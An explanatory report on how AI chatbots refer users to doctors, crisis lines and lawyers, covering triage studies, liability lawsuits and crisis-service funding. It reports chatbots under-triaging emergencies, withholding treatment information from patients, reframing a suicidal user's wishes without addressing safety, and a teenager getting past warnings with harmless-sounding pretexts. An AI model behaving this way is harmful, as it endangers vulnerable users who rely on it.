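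Therapy is worth waiting for, which is why the wait is costly. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 409 trials, Cuijpers and colleagues found that cognitive behavioural therapy reduced depression by 0.79 standard deviations relative to control groups, so the average treated patient ended up better off than about 79% of the controls. In a 2005 trial by Brown and colleagues, 120 people who had recently attempted suicide received either usual care or usual care plus ten sessions of cognitive therapy, and over the next 18 months 42% of the first group and 24% of the second made another attempt. (Trials that use a waiting list as the control tend to exaggerate the benefit, so the true effect on depression is probably somewhat smaller.)

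### The disclaimer went, the referral stayed

For physical illness, the usual handoff is a sentence telling the user to see a doctor. Reports in 2025 that chatbots had largely stopped giving medical warnings were based on *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), which tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 real medical questions, each asked three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

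The study counted a statement as a disclaimer only if it told the user that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The researchers deliberately didn't count answers that only suggested consulting a physician. The study therefore shows that models stopped describing their own limits, but not whether they stopped referring people.

The baseline is also a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and how often it included disclaimers didn't match how dangerous the topic was. They appeared in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 13.7% of those about emergencies, but in 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Losing them may not have reduced users' protection much.

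Models now almost always refer people to a professional, at least on mental health. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily et al., 2026) tested 41 models on 19 case descriptions, each written in three versions, as a clinician, a caregiver and a patient. For the patient and caregiver versions, 95% of the answers recommended a professional, but only 14% had a disclaimer. The table shows results for the patient version.

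| Model | Recommended a professional | Gave a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 62% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

Twenty-one of the models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while a few still included one routinely. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended a professional about as often as its successors do, which suggests that referral never declined.

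The 95% may be somewhat too high. A language model counted the referrals, and in a sample that humans also checked, the model found a referral in 85% of answers and the humans found one in 74%. That difference is too small to change the overall conclusion.

Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked the models simply what they would recommend, the models named it in 92% of their answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When asked specifically about medication, the models named it in 79% of their answers to patients, so they had the information but mostly left it out when patients asked the general question.

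There is a case for just telling a patient to see a doctor, because the patient can't get a prescription drug without a prescriber, who is likely to know about it. But not every doctor knows every treatment, and a patient who has never heard of a drug can't ask about it. The referral is more useful if it includes what to ask the doctor.

### How urgent the chatbot thinks it is

Almost every answer includes a referral, so the harder test is whether it names the right kind of care and how soon the person needs it. Over-triage, or sending someone to more urgent care than they need, wastes their time and money and takes an appointment from someone else. People can die from under-triage, which means sending them to less urgent care than they need.

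*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. It used 60 cases in 16 variations each. In 51.6% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In 64.8% of the cases that could safely have stayed at home, it recommended more care than necessary, mostly a routine appointment and never a visit to an emergency department.

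The 51.6% comes from only two emergencies, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, each written in two ways. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. It seems to recognise obvious emergencies but make more errors when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress.

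Much of the error may also come from the test. The prompts demanded one of four letters and forbade follow-up questions, which isn't how people use a chatbot. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran the same 60 cases through six general models, but not through ChatGPT Health. With the original prompts, these models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 16.7% of responses. When they received the cases in a patient's words and answered freely, the rate was 50%. But all of those errors were advice to get care the same day, which the scoring scale grouped with advice to wait up to 48 hours.

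Same-day care may still be too slow for someone who is struggling to breathe, but it is a much smaller mistake than two days at home. In addition, 60% of the free answers told the patient what to check or report before settling on a course. Real conversations could go better than the test because the patient can answer, or worse because real patients leave things out and may repeat what their family thinks. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of borderline cases, up from 3.3%, and slightly more than half of the changes were towards less urgent care.

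Later tests on other conditions found lower error rates. The table combines results from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression*.

| Topic | Chatbot | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
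| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Depression in older people | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Depression in older people | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Depression in older people | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

In five of these six rows, under-triage (missing people who need hospital) was more common than over-triage (sending people who don't), the opposite of what one would expect from a cautious chatbot. On the high-risk breathing cases, under-triage ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1. Recommending a professional in every answer evidently doesn't protect people who need one immediately, and it may make an unsafe answer look safe.

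Older, purpose-built triage tools made similar errors in the opposite proportions, with over-triage more common than under-triage. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. None of the studies reported a serious injury or death attributed to the tool. In one study, 53% of the people the tool classed as emergencies didn't visit an emergency department within 48 hours, so people don't always follow referrals for physical illness either.

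Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in showing suicidal patients a banner linking to the 988 Lifeline. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to one patient, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message. It appeared in four of 14 versions of such cases, and less reliably for people who had thought of a method than for someone who hadn't. Whatever triggers the banner seems to work separately from the model's assessment of the patient, since ChatGPT Health advised that one patient to see a doctor within 48 hours in all 32 responses, with or without the test results.

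### What happened when England scripted its triage

NHS 111 is England's phone line for urgent problems that aren't obviously emergencies. Call handlers without clinical training read scripted questions from a screen, and software rates how urgent the problem is. The service is therefore a useful test of whether cautious, automated referral increases demand for ambulances and emergency departments.

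Turner and colleagues (2013) compared four areas that piloted the service with three that didn't. In the first year, ambulance call-outs rose by 2.9% relative to the comparison areas (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 4.8%), while visits to emergency departments didn't detectably change. The service had been expected to steer people away from emergency care. It didn't, but it didn't cause a large increase in demand either.

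Anderson and Roland (2015) studied a scheme in which general practitioners (GPs) reviewed patients whom 111 call handlers were about to send to an emergency department. The GPs sent only about a quarter of them there. The call handlers' scripts are cautious because their writers have more to fear from one missed heart attack than from a hundred unnecessary trips. GPs can be less cautious because they can ask questions that aren't in the script, as a chatbot also can.

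Neither study can show how chatbots affect demand. Callers to 111 have already decided to seek help from the health service, while many chatbot users are only curious. OpenAI reports that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. If ChatGPT's advice led one in a thousand of them to book an appointment they didn't need, that would add about 230,000 appointments a week worldwide.

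### Whether caution leads to better decisions

The decline in disclaimers doesn't show whether people make better or worse decisions when chatbots refer them less, because referrals apparently didn't decline. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* scored 908 answers from four models on a scale from no disclaimer to urgent advice to get care, but like the other audits, it didn't measure what people did after reading the answers.

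The best evidence on what people do comes from *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial covering more than 10,000 visits to a large Chinese public hospital. The trial gave some patients access to a chatbot before their outpatient appointments. The chatbot attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to liability, since a developer might be blamed for a harmful drug but won't pay for an unnecessary test.

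Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, yet the offer alone changed what doctors did. The share of patients who got a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending didn't change. Patients were slightly less likely to come back within two weeks, but this could be due to chance, or to people going elsewhere.

Prescribing fewer antibiotics may well be an improvement in a hospital where nearly nine in ten patients leave with a prescription. But some patients who went without antibiotics may have needed them, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that patients were better off overall. Patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, though some of these survey estimates are imprecise. But their doctors found them easier to talk to and clearer about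 their symptoms.

All of these patients already had an appointment, so the trial didn't test whether telling people to "see a doctor" makes them more likely to see one. It does show that a developer's caution can affect what doctors prescribe. A default that looks harmless in a single answer can shift costs to a health system that had no part in choosing it.

### "Consult a lawyer"

In the United States, people generally have no right to a free lawyer in civil cases, such as evictions, debt claims and custody disputes. The Legal Services Corporation, through which Congress funds civil legal aid, last published a large study of unmet need in 2022. It found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that had substantially affected them. They had sought a lawyer's help for only a quarter of their problems.

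People who do ask for legal aid often get none. The organisations the corporation funds turned away 49% of requests for lack of resources, and could fully meet the need in only 56% of the cases they helped with. If 100 eligible people followed a chatbot's advice to contact legal aid and fared like the average applicant, 49 would get no help, 22 would get some but not enough, and 29 would get what they needed. People who earn slightly too much to qualify would have to pay, and many can't.

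The main weakness of legal referral is therefore legal aid's limited capacity, whereas the main weakness of crisis line referral is that most people never call. A suicidal person who calls 988 will probably get an answer within a minute, but getting more people to call legal aid would mostly lengthen the queue. A tenant may also have only days to respond to an eviction notice, and can lose the case by default while waiting to hear back. Telling that tenant the deadline and the name of the form is more useful than advising them to find a lawyer.

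Chen and colleagues cite research by Shah and Levy (2026), who found that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in American federal civil courts. This could mean that more people with sound claims can bring them without a lawyer, or that more people are filing weak cases they will lose. We can't tell which by counting filings. For most of these people, the fair comparison is with having no lawyer, rather than with having a good one.

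## Who carries the risk after a handoff

The main criticism of the default is that a handoff can reduce the developer's risk without making the user any safer, and that it shifts the work to services the developer doesn't fund.

The complaints about harm to users and strain on services partly conflict. If few people act on a referral, users stay in danger but crisis lines get little extra work, whereas if the lines get much busier, it is because many people are calling, and a lot of them get help. The strongest part of the charge is that a referral protects the developer whether or not anyone calls.

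### Legal, clinical and financial risk

Legal risk is the chance of having to pay damages or a penalty when a user comes to harm. After a referral, the developer can argue in its defence that the chatbot pointed the user to help and the user didn't take it. If a court accepts that defence, the user or their family bears the loss. The legal risk doesn't pass to the crisis line, which isn't responsible for someone who never calls.

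Carrying clinical risk means being responsible for noticing that someone is getting worse and acting on it. A doctor who sends a patient to a colleague normally stays responsible until the colleague takes over. When an AI only tells a user to contact a helpline, nobody takes over until a counsellor answers, so people who don't get through have to keep themselves safe. Sophie Rottenberg already had a therapist, but a therapist can't act on suicidal thoughts that a patient has shared only with a chatbot.

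OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature shifts some of this work to a friend or relative. As the company described it to NPR in Michigan Public's story, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they see a serious concern, the contact gets a brief message that self-harm came up, which does not include any of the chat. The contact then has to decide what to do, knowing less than the company does and probably without training.

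Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins thinks the feature puts the responsibility back on the user, who has to set it up and can avoid it by opening another account. She also worries that a contact who turns down the invitation could add to the user's distress. Still, the feature can let another person find out about the danger even if the user never calls anyone.

The financial risk falls on crisis lines. A developer spends almost nothing to display the 988 Lifeline's number. Federal funding for the Lifeline works out to about $64 per contact, and the full cost is higher because states also pay. Crisis lines bear this cost only when users follow the referral, so a chatbot that persuaded more users to make contact would increase the lines' costs.

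### Why referrals suit developers

A referral is easy to count, and once a company has written the message, sending it to another million users costs almost nothing. A journalist, regulator or juror can find the referral in the transcript, but the transcript usually doesn't show what the user did next.

A company also faces much more legal risk from failing to refer someone than from referring them unnecessarily. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If a chatbot just gives all hundred a phone number, many may feel worse, but hardly anyone sues over feeling dismissed. If it gives no number, the families of the three or four who die have an obvious complaint. A company that cared only about lawsuits would therefore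 refer everyone, even if this left the hundred slightly worse off overall.

The same fear can push companies towards hard stops. EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*, a briefing for businesses, advises AI companies to end sessions automatically at the first sign of emotional distress. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his family joined a lawsuit against OpenAI. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son expressed suicidal thoughts, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A company that read only this complaint might decide to end such conversations immediately, despite the harm a hard stop can do.

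But developers have a commercial reason to keep the conversation going. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business model of general-purpose chatbots is to keep people engaged for as long as possible. A hard stop sends users away, while giving them a helpline number and continuing to talk meets the developer's legal concerns and keeps them engaged. Continuing may also be better for the user than a hard stop, so the benefit to the developer doesn't make it a bad practice.

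### The Raine case

The clearest example of a company using referrals in its defence is the case of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named SB 1119. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports their claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that ChatGPT only sometimes offered crisis resources.

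OpenAI's lawyers responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times, according to The Star's *OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame in teen’s death by suicide* (2025). They denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said he had told it about serious risk factors that began several years before he first used it.

OpenAI also blamed how the teenager used ChatGPT. It argued that he shouldn't have used it without a parent's consent or bypassed its protections, according to Davies (2025), *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*. The company cited its terms of use, in which users accept that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk", according to a repost of an NBC News story, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

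The family doesn't dispute that ChatGPT gave their son the hotline number many times, but they say he could easily get past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and said it ignored evidence that the company had rushed the model to market without full testing. A lawyer for the family also told PolitiFact that OpenAI was being disingenuous in shifting the liability.

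The two sides mostly disagree about how much the referrals matter. The referrals are some evidence against the claim that ChatGPT steered him away from other people. But by the hundredth, it should have been clear that the earlier ones hadn't made him safe. The number of referrals also suggests that the system repeatedly detected the danger, which helps the family argue that OpenAI should have done something else.

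OpenAI's filing includes Raine telling ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). This weakens OpenAI's count of how often ChatGPT advised him to do so. If he had reached out, he was already following part of the advice, and the count can't show why that wasn't enough.

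The Washington Post (2025) counted 74 suicide warnings. OpenAI's figure is probably higher because it also includes advice to turn to trusted people.

OpenAI first gave the court the full transcripts under seal. In a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

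### Where the lawsuits stand

The Raine case is now part of a group of coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the first twelve in February 2026 (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published that day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

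Who carries the risk depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from product liability law. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, points out that courts have typically treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether they will apply strict product liability to chatbots.

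Referrals would probably help OpenAI more if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care. A hundred referrals are direct evidence that it took some, though the family can reply that a careful company would have changed its approach long before the hundredth. Strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, however careful its maker was, and a warning generally doesn't excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer.

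A federal court is hearing similar claims. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg let a wrongful-death suit proceed alongside a related case in California's courts, according to Courthouse News. The suit, which includes a failure-to-warn claim, is on behalf of the estate of a man who, according to a related suit, killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT.

State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says the main charge in the eight new suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states cite, among other things, guardrails that are easy to get around. On this theory, advertising a safeguard that doesn't work can increase a company's legal exposure. A developer that tells parents its chatbot connects teenagers to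 help would be wise to check that it does.

### When a referral does more good than harm

A simple formula helps separate the user's interests from the developer's. It needs five quantities:

- *u* is uptake
- *a* is the answer rate
- *b* is how much better off an answered contact leaves someone than the best reply the chatbot could have given
- *h* is how much worse off people are if they leave without help
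- *q* is the harm from delays to other callers, per person referred

Of all the people referred, a share *ua* reach a counsellor and the remaining 1 − *ua* don't. The net effect per person is:

net effect = *uab* − (1 − *ua*)*h* − *q*

Suppose counsellors answer 90% of contacts and nobody else has to wait longer, so *a* is 0.9 and *q* is zero. The referral then does good overall only if *h* is less than *ua* ÷ (1 − *ua*) times *b*. The table shows this limit for several levels of uptake, including 16% and 40%, the low and high estimates for a plain list of services in the Koko trial.

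| Uptake | Reach a counsellor, per 1,000 referred | Don't reach one | Referral does good if *h* is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 991 | 0.01*b* |
| 5% | 45 | 955 | 0.05*b* |
| 16% | 144 | 856 | 0.17*b* |
| 40% | 360 | 640 | 0.56*b* |

For example, suppose uptake is 16% and reaching a counsellor is worth 10 points. If everyone who leaves without help loses one point, the 1,000 people gain 1,440 points and lose 856, so the referral is worthwhile. If they lose two points each, the loss is 1,712 and the referral does more harm than good.

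Nobody has measured *b*, *h* or *q*. Studies of crisis lines haven't compared callers with people who got a good reply from a chatbot. *b* is also an average, which has to include callers who get an unwanted rescue. Because *b* measures counsellors' advantage over the chatbot, it may shrink as chatbots improve, even if counsellors don't get worse.

The delay to others depends on staffing. In the earlier example of a centre with 18 counsellors, a rise from 60 to 66 contacts an hour added 4.5 minutes to the average wait with no extra staff. Each extra contact therefore added 45 minutes to other people's total waiting time, or about seven minutes per person referred if 16% of them make contact. The harm done by each minute of waiting is unknown, but presumably greater for someone close to acting on suicidal thoughts.

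Developers have the most control over *h*. If the chatbot gives the number and still replies as well as it can, people who don't call lose very little. As *h* approaches zero, a referral does good even if almost nobody calls, as long as the helplines can handle the calls they get. After a hard stop, people who don't call lose the whole conversation, so the case against hard stops is much stronger than the case against referrals. Referrals can still do some harm when the conversation continues, for instance if repeated ones annoy a user so much that they stop mentioning suicidal thoughts.

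### Replies to the charge

Crisis lines generally want people to know about them. The Dutch helpline paid for a trial of ways to get more people to contact it, and 988 shortened its pre-chat survey so that more people would reach the queue. Wilcox would like AI companies to do more with 988. It would therefore be odd to accuse developers of forcing unwanted work on these services. But a service that welcomes publicity can still struggle when demand rises suddenly and without warning, as 988 did in the summer of 2024.

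The studies of 988's launch conflict, but there is some evidence that more contact saves lives, and the extra contacts don't need to save many to be worth funding. American government agencies commonly value preventing a death at over $10 million. At $64 a contact, a crisis line would cover its cost if it prevented one death in about 156,000 contacts, even if it did no other good. If an extra contact really cost ten times as much, the line would need to prevent one death in about 16,000. The evidence doesn't prove that crisis lines achieve either rate, but both are modest requirements for a service whose callers are often suicidal. So the cost of extra contacts is mainly a reason to fund crisis lines, rather than a reason for chatbots to stop mentioning them.

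Developers could also reply that few referred users call, so the burden on services must be small. This is probably true at present, but if hardly anyone calls, most referred users are no safer for having the number, and developers have less reason to cite the referral as protection.

Chatbots may take some load off crisis lines. If they do, the developer is providing a service of its own, and crisis lines may benefit. Whether users also benefit depends on which of them don't call a crisis line as a result. A lonely person who wanted company may be fine with a chatbot, but someone close to attempting suicide may never reach the counsellor who would have made a safety plan with them.

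### Making developers pay

The most direct remedy for the costs that referrals shift onto human services is for developers to help fund those services. A fee on chatbots could work like the monthly phone fees that some American states charge for the 988 crisis line.

The amounts would be small. In the middle case of the earlier stress test, contacts from ChatGPT would cost about $130 million a year. If a fifth of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are American, that is about seven cents per American user per month, less than the lowest state phone fee. At 1% uptake, which may be more realistic, the cost would be about $8 million a year, or less than half a cent per American user per month.

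How the fee is calculated matters more than its size. Developers could save money by making referrals less persuasive if they paid for each person who called, or by detecting fewer suicidal users if they paid for each one they flagged. A fee based on the total number of users avoids both problems. It would also cover people who hear about 988 from a chatbot but call from another phone, even though nobody can trace those calls to the developer.

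A crisis line that relied on OpenAI's money might hesitate to criticise ChatGPT, so sending the payments through a public fund would be safer. But an American fund wouldn't help services abroad, such as Tele-MANAS in India.

Saltz and Leibowicz mention Anthropic's partnership with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, and OpenAI uses ThroughLine to find local helplines. Neither partner is a crisis line, so these arrangements may direct more users to the right number without adding anyone to answer it. Wilcox goes further and proposes bringing a trained person into the chat. Someone would have to employ that person, and developers are the obvious candidates.

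### Reporting what happens next

California's coming requirement to report the number of crisis notifications encourages the same kind of counting that OpenAI used in its defence in the Raine case. A more useful report would include how many separate people got a referral, how many of them tapped the button to call or text, and how many later said they had reached someone. It would also include how many conversations the chatbot ended.

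Saltz and Leibowicz say the industry should aim for "transparent and privacy-preserving insight" into how users behave and whether interventions work. They say legal sensitivity and competition limit what companies share. When NPR asked how many people use Trusted Contact, OpenAI said it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

A company has a good legal reason not to check whether users follow its referrals. If it found that 95% of suicidal users ignored them, and then changed nothing, a plaintiff could use the finding as proof that it knew the safeguard didn't work. A company that never checks has no such finding to disclose. Voluntary reporting therefore puts the developers that study their results most closely at a legal disadvantage. A legal duty to measure would remove the advantage of not knowing.

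A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals report medical errors to patient safety organisations without most of that material becoming evidence in lawsuits. A similar law for chatbots would probably produce more honest data, but it could also keep relevant evidence from families like the Raines. One compromise would protect aggregate results but leave a user's own transcript and safety flags available to the court.

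### Checking that someone is there

A duty to check that a service is open would deal with the worst kind of handoff, in which the user follows the chatbot's referral and reaches nobody. At a minimum, the developer would have to confirm that the number works, that the service covers the user's country and language, and that it is open at that hour. OpenAI's arrangement with ThroughLine addresses part of this, but products built on the same models may not all have access to ThroughLine's directory.

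Such a duty would have caught the referrals of British users to American numbers, and the closure of 988's LGBTQ+ youth service. It wouldn't catch a long queue unless crisis lines published their current waits. The 988 Lifeline already measures waits but reports them after the fact. With live figures, a chatbot could tell someone that the wait is 12 minutes by text and under a minute by phone, and let them choose.

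Crisis lines would need money and staff to supply that information, which is another argument for a shared fund. Smaller developers could then use the same directory instead of each keeping a list of numbers that would go out of date.

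## What a chatbot can do besides refer

A chatbot that has given a crisis number can also keep talking with the user, offer a short exercise, alert someone the user chose earlier, or connect the user to a trained person. Researchers haven't yet shown that any of these prevents suicide attempts when a chatbot does it. The options differ in how much human time they need, from none to clinicians on call overnight.

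### Staying in the conversation

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) gives unusually specific instructions for a model that stays in the conversation. If a user seems to be at elevated risk, the model should respond to what they have shared, ask directly about their safety, and mention 988, along with 911 or an emergency room for immediate danger. It should also encourage them to contact a trusted person or a professional, and may suggest one brief coping exercise. With other users, it should not bring up suicide unless their message calls for it. The model must never tell any user that it has alerted someone, since a person who thinks help is on the way may stop looking for it.

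The chatbot can then help the user write a safety plan. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" isn't a safety plan. A full plan covers warning signs, coping strategies, people to contact and how to keep anything dangerous out of reach. A chatbot could ask about each part in turn and press for detail when an answer is vague. If the user says "a friend", for example, it could ask for the friend's name and number and for a second person to try. The user could then save the plan somewhere easy to find.

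Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, call safety planning one of the most effective ways to reduce suicidal behaviour. But they say a plan's quality depends strongly on the professional's training, and their pilot used AI to train clinicians rather than to write plans with patients. The evidence for plans made with a clinician therefore doesn't show that a chatbot's plans would work as well, and nobody seems to have published a trial testing this.

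A simpler option is rehearsal, in which the chatbot helps the user decide what to say to a friend or counsellor, and can draft the first message. For people nervous about calling a helpline, OpenAI suggests opening with "I've never done this before. Can you help?" The closest evidence is the trial in which veterans made a practice call with a therapist beside them and later reported less suicidal behaviour.

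A chatbot could also help many users rehearse what to tell a therapist they already have. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 42% of the chatbot users surveyed were in psychological treatment, and 64% of those hadn't told their therapist about the chatbot. The American Psychological Association found that more than three-quarters of psychologists have patients who discuss AI in therapy, but this is consistent with most patients not mentioning it, since a psychologist may see dozens of patients. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist didn't know she was suicidal, so helping a user write two sentences to read out at the next appointment might do more than giving them a new phone number.

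None of this takes any human time until the user contacts someone. The main danger is that the chatbot continues the conversation but stops addressing the user's safety. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a language model played a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. When she first disclosed them, chatbots asked directly about her safety. Later in the conversation, Gemini described her wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, without mentioning her safety or a crisis service. The researchers chose these examples from a single run, so the examples show that a reply can sound warm and still miss the danger, but not how often this happens.

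### Short self-guided exercises

A single-session intervention is a psychological programme that someone can finish in one sitting. The format is practical because, as Ajmani and colleagues note, the most common number of therapy sessions people attend is one.

*Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) reports the best-known test on a social network. Tumblr users who searched for any of more than 1,300 terms related to mental health saw links to crisis lines and other resources, and also got a direct message from KokoBot asking them to describe a bad situation they were facing. Classifiers sorted the replies and directed users to peer support, crisis lines or one of three programmes lasting five to eight minutes. Users who said they were struggling with self-harm saw crisis lines as well as a link to a programme called Project SAVE, so the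 programme supplemented the referral rather than replacing it.

In another programme, Project ABC, users chose something they valued, such as friendship or a hobby, and planned a small action towards it. They then worked out what might get in the way and how they would deal with it.

Users completed the three programmes 6,179 times between March 2021 and February 2022. The table shows how their answers changed from just before a programme to just after it. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The last column converts the effect size into the share of people who would have improved if the changes followed a bell curve.

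| Programme | What changed | Effect size | Implied share who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project ABC | Less hopelessness | 0.81 | 79% |
| REFRAME | Less hopelessness | 0.88 | 81% |
| Project SAVE | Less self-hate | 0.67 | 75% |
| Project SAVE | More desire to stop self-harm | 0.40 | 66% |

These are large changes for an exercise that takes a few minutes, but the study had no control group. People who search for such terms are often at a low point and might have felt better ten minutes later anyway. Only about 25% to 57% of those who started a programme finished it, and those who didn't may have found it useless. The study didn't measure suicidal thoughts or follow anyone beyond the end of the exercise. Morris works for Koko.

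Randomised trials of longer versions make it more likely that some of the benefit is real. In a trial of 2,452 adolescents, a 20- to 30-minute version of Project ABC reduced hopelessness immediately and depressive symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive programme. In a trial of 565 young people, a 30-minute version of Project SAVE reduced self-hatred and increased the desire to stop self-harm by the end of the session, again compared with an active control.

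Offering the exercise where people already are seems to help a lot. When researchers advertised similar programmes on Instagram, nearly 700 young people clicked through to a separate website over six months, and 187 finished a programme. A chatbot could offer an exercise without sending the user elsewhere. This would need no staff, but it would be much better suited to someone who is hopeless and has time to think than to someone who is about to act.

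Recent trials of AI chatbots provide little evidence about people at risk of suicide. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot, but measured depression, anxiety and well-being rather than suicide risk. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* compared two versions of the Woebot app among 160 adults for two weeks, with no follow-up. The most relevant study from 2026, on Sona, had no control group and mainly tested whether clinicians could reach flagged users.

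### Alerting someone the user has chosen

Users must set up ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature in advance. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an adult with a personal account can name one other adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. Reviewers look at a conversation and can alert the contact only after ChatGPT has told the user that this may happen.

In the alert, OpenAI asks the contact to get in touch with the user, and explains that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the person safe or acting as a counsellor and that the system may have misread the conversation. OpenAI advises contacts to find a private moment, listen, and help the person get more support if they need it. This advice is close to what gatekeeper training teaches, but contacts get it from a web page when they may already be frightened.

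ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can be slow to bring help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets a goal of reviewing each case in under an hour, and the contact then has to notice the message. The company says the feature isn't an emergency service.

The reviewers' time also limits how far it can grow. Suppose that 1% of the estimated 1.2 million at-risk users a week had a trusted contact, and that each review took ten minutes. That would be 2,000 hours of work a week, or about 50 full-time reviewers. If all of them had a contact, it would take about 5,000. (The ten minutes is an assumption, and OpenAI may send only the most serious of these cases to review.)

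At present, the bigger problem may be that few people know Trusted Contact exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), Rhitu Chatterjee checked with her editor and several other users, and ChatGPT hadn't told any of them about it. A colleague then opened a new account, and the set-up didn't mention it. When she asked about it in a spoken conversation, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after being corrected. OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone typing shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

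That is a bad time to ask, because the user has to choose someone, explain the role and wait, perhaps for days, for them to accept. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention non-profit Now Matters Now, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. People in her organisation's focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, had asked for something they could set up while thinking clearly. Offering the feature when someone opens an account would fit that request much better.

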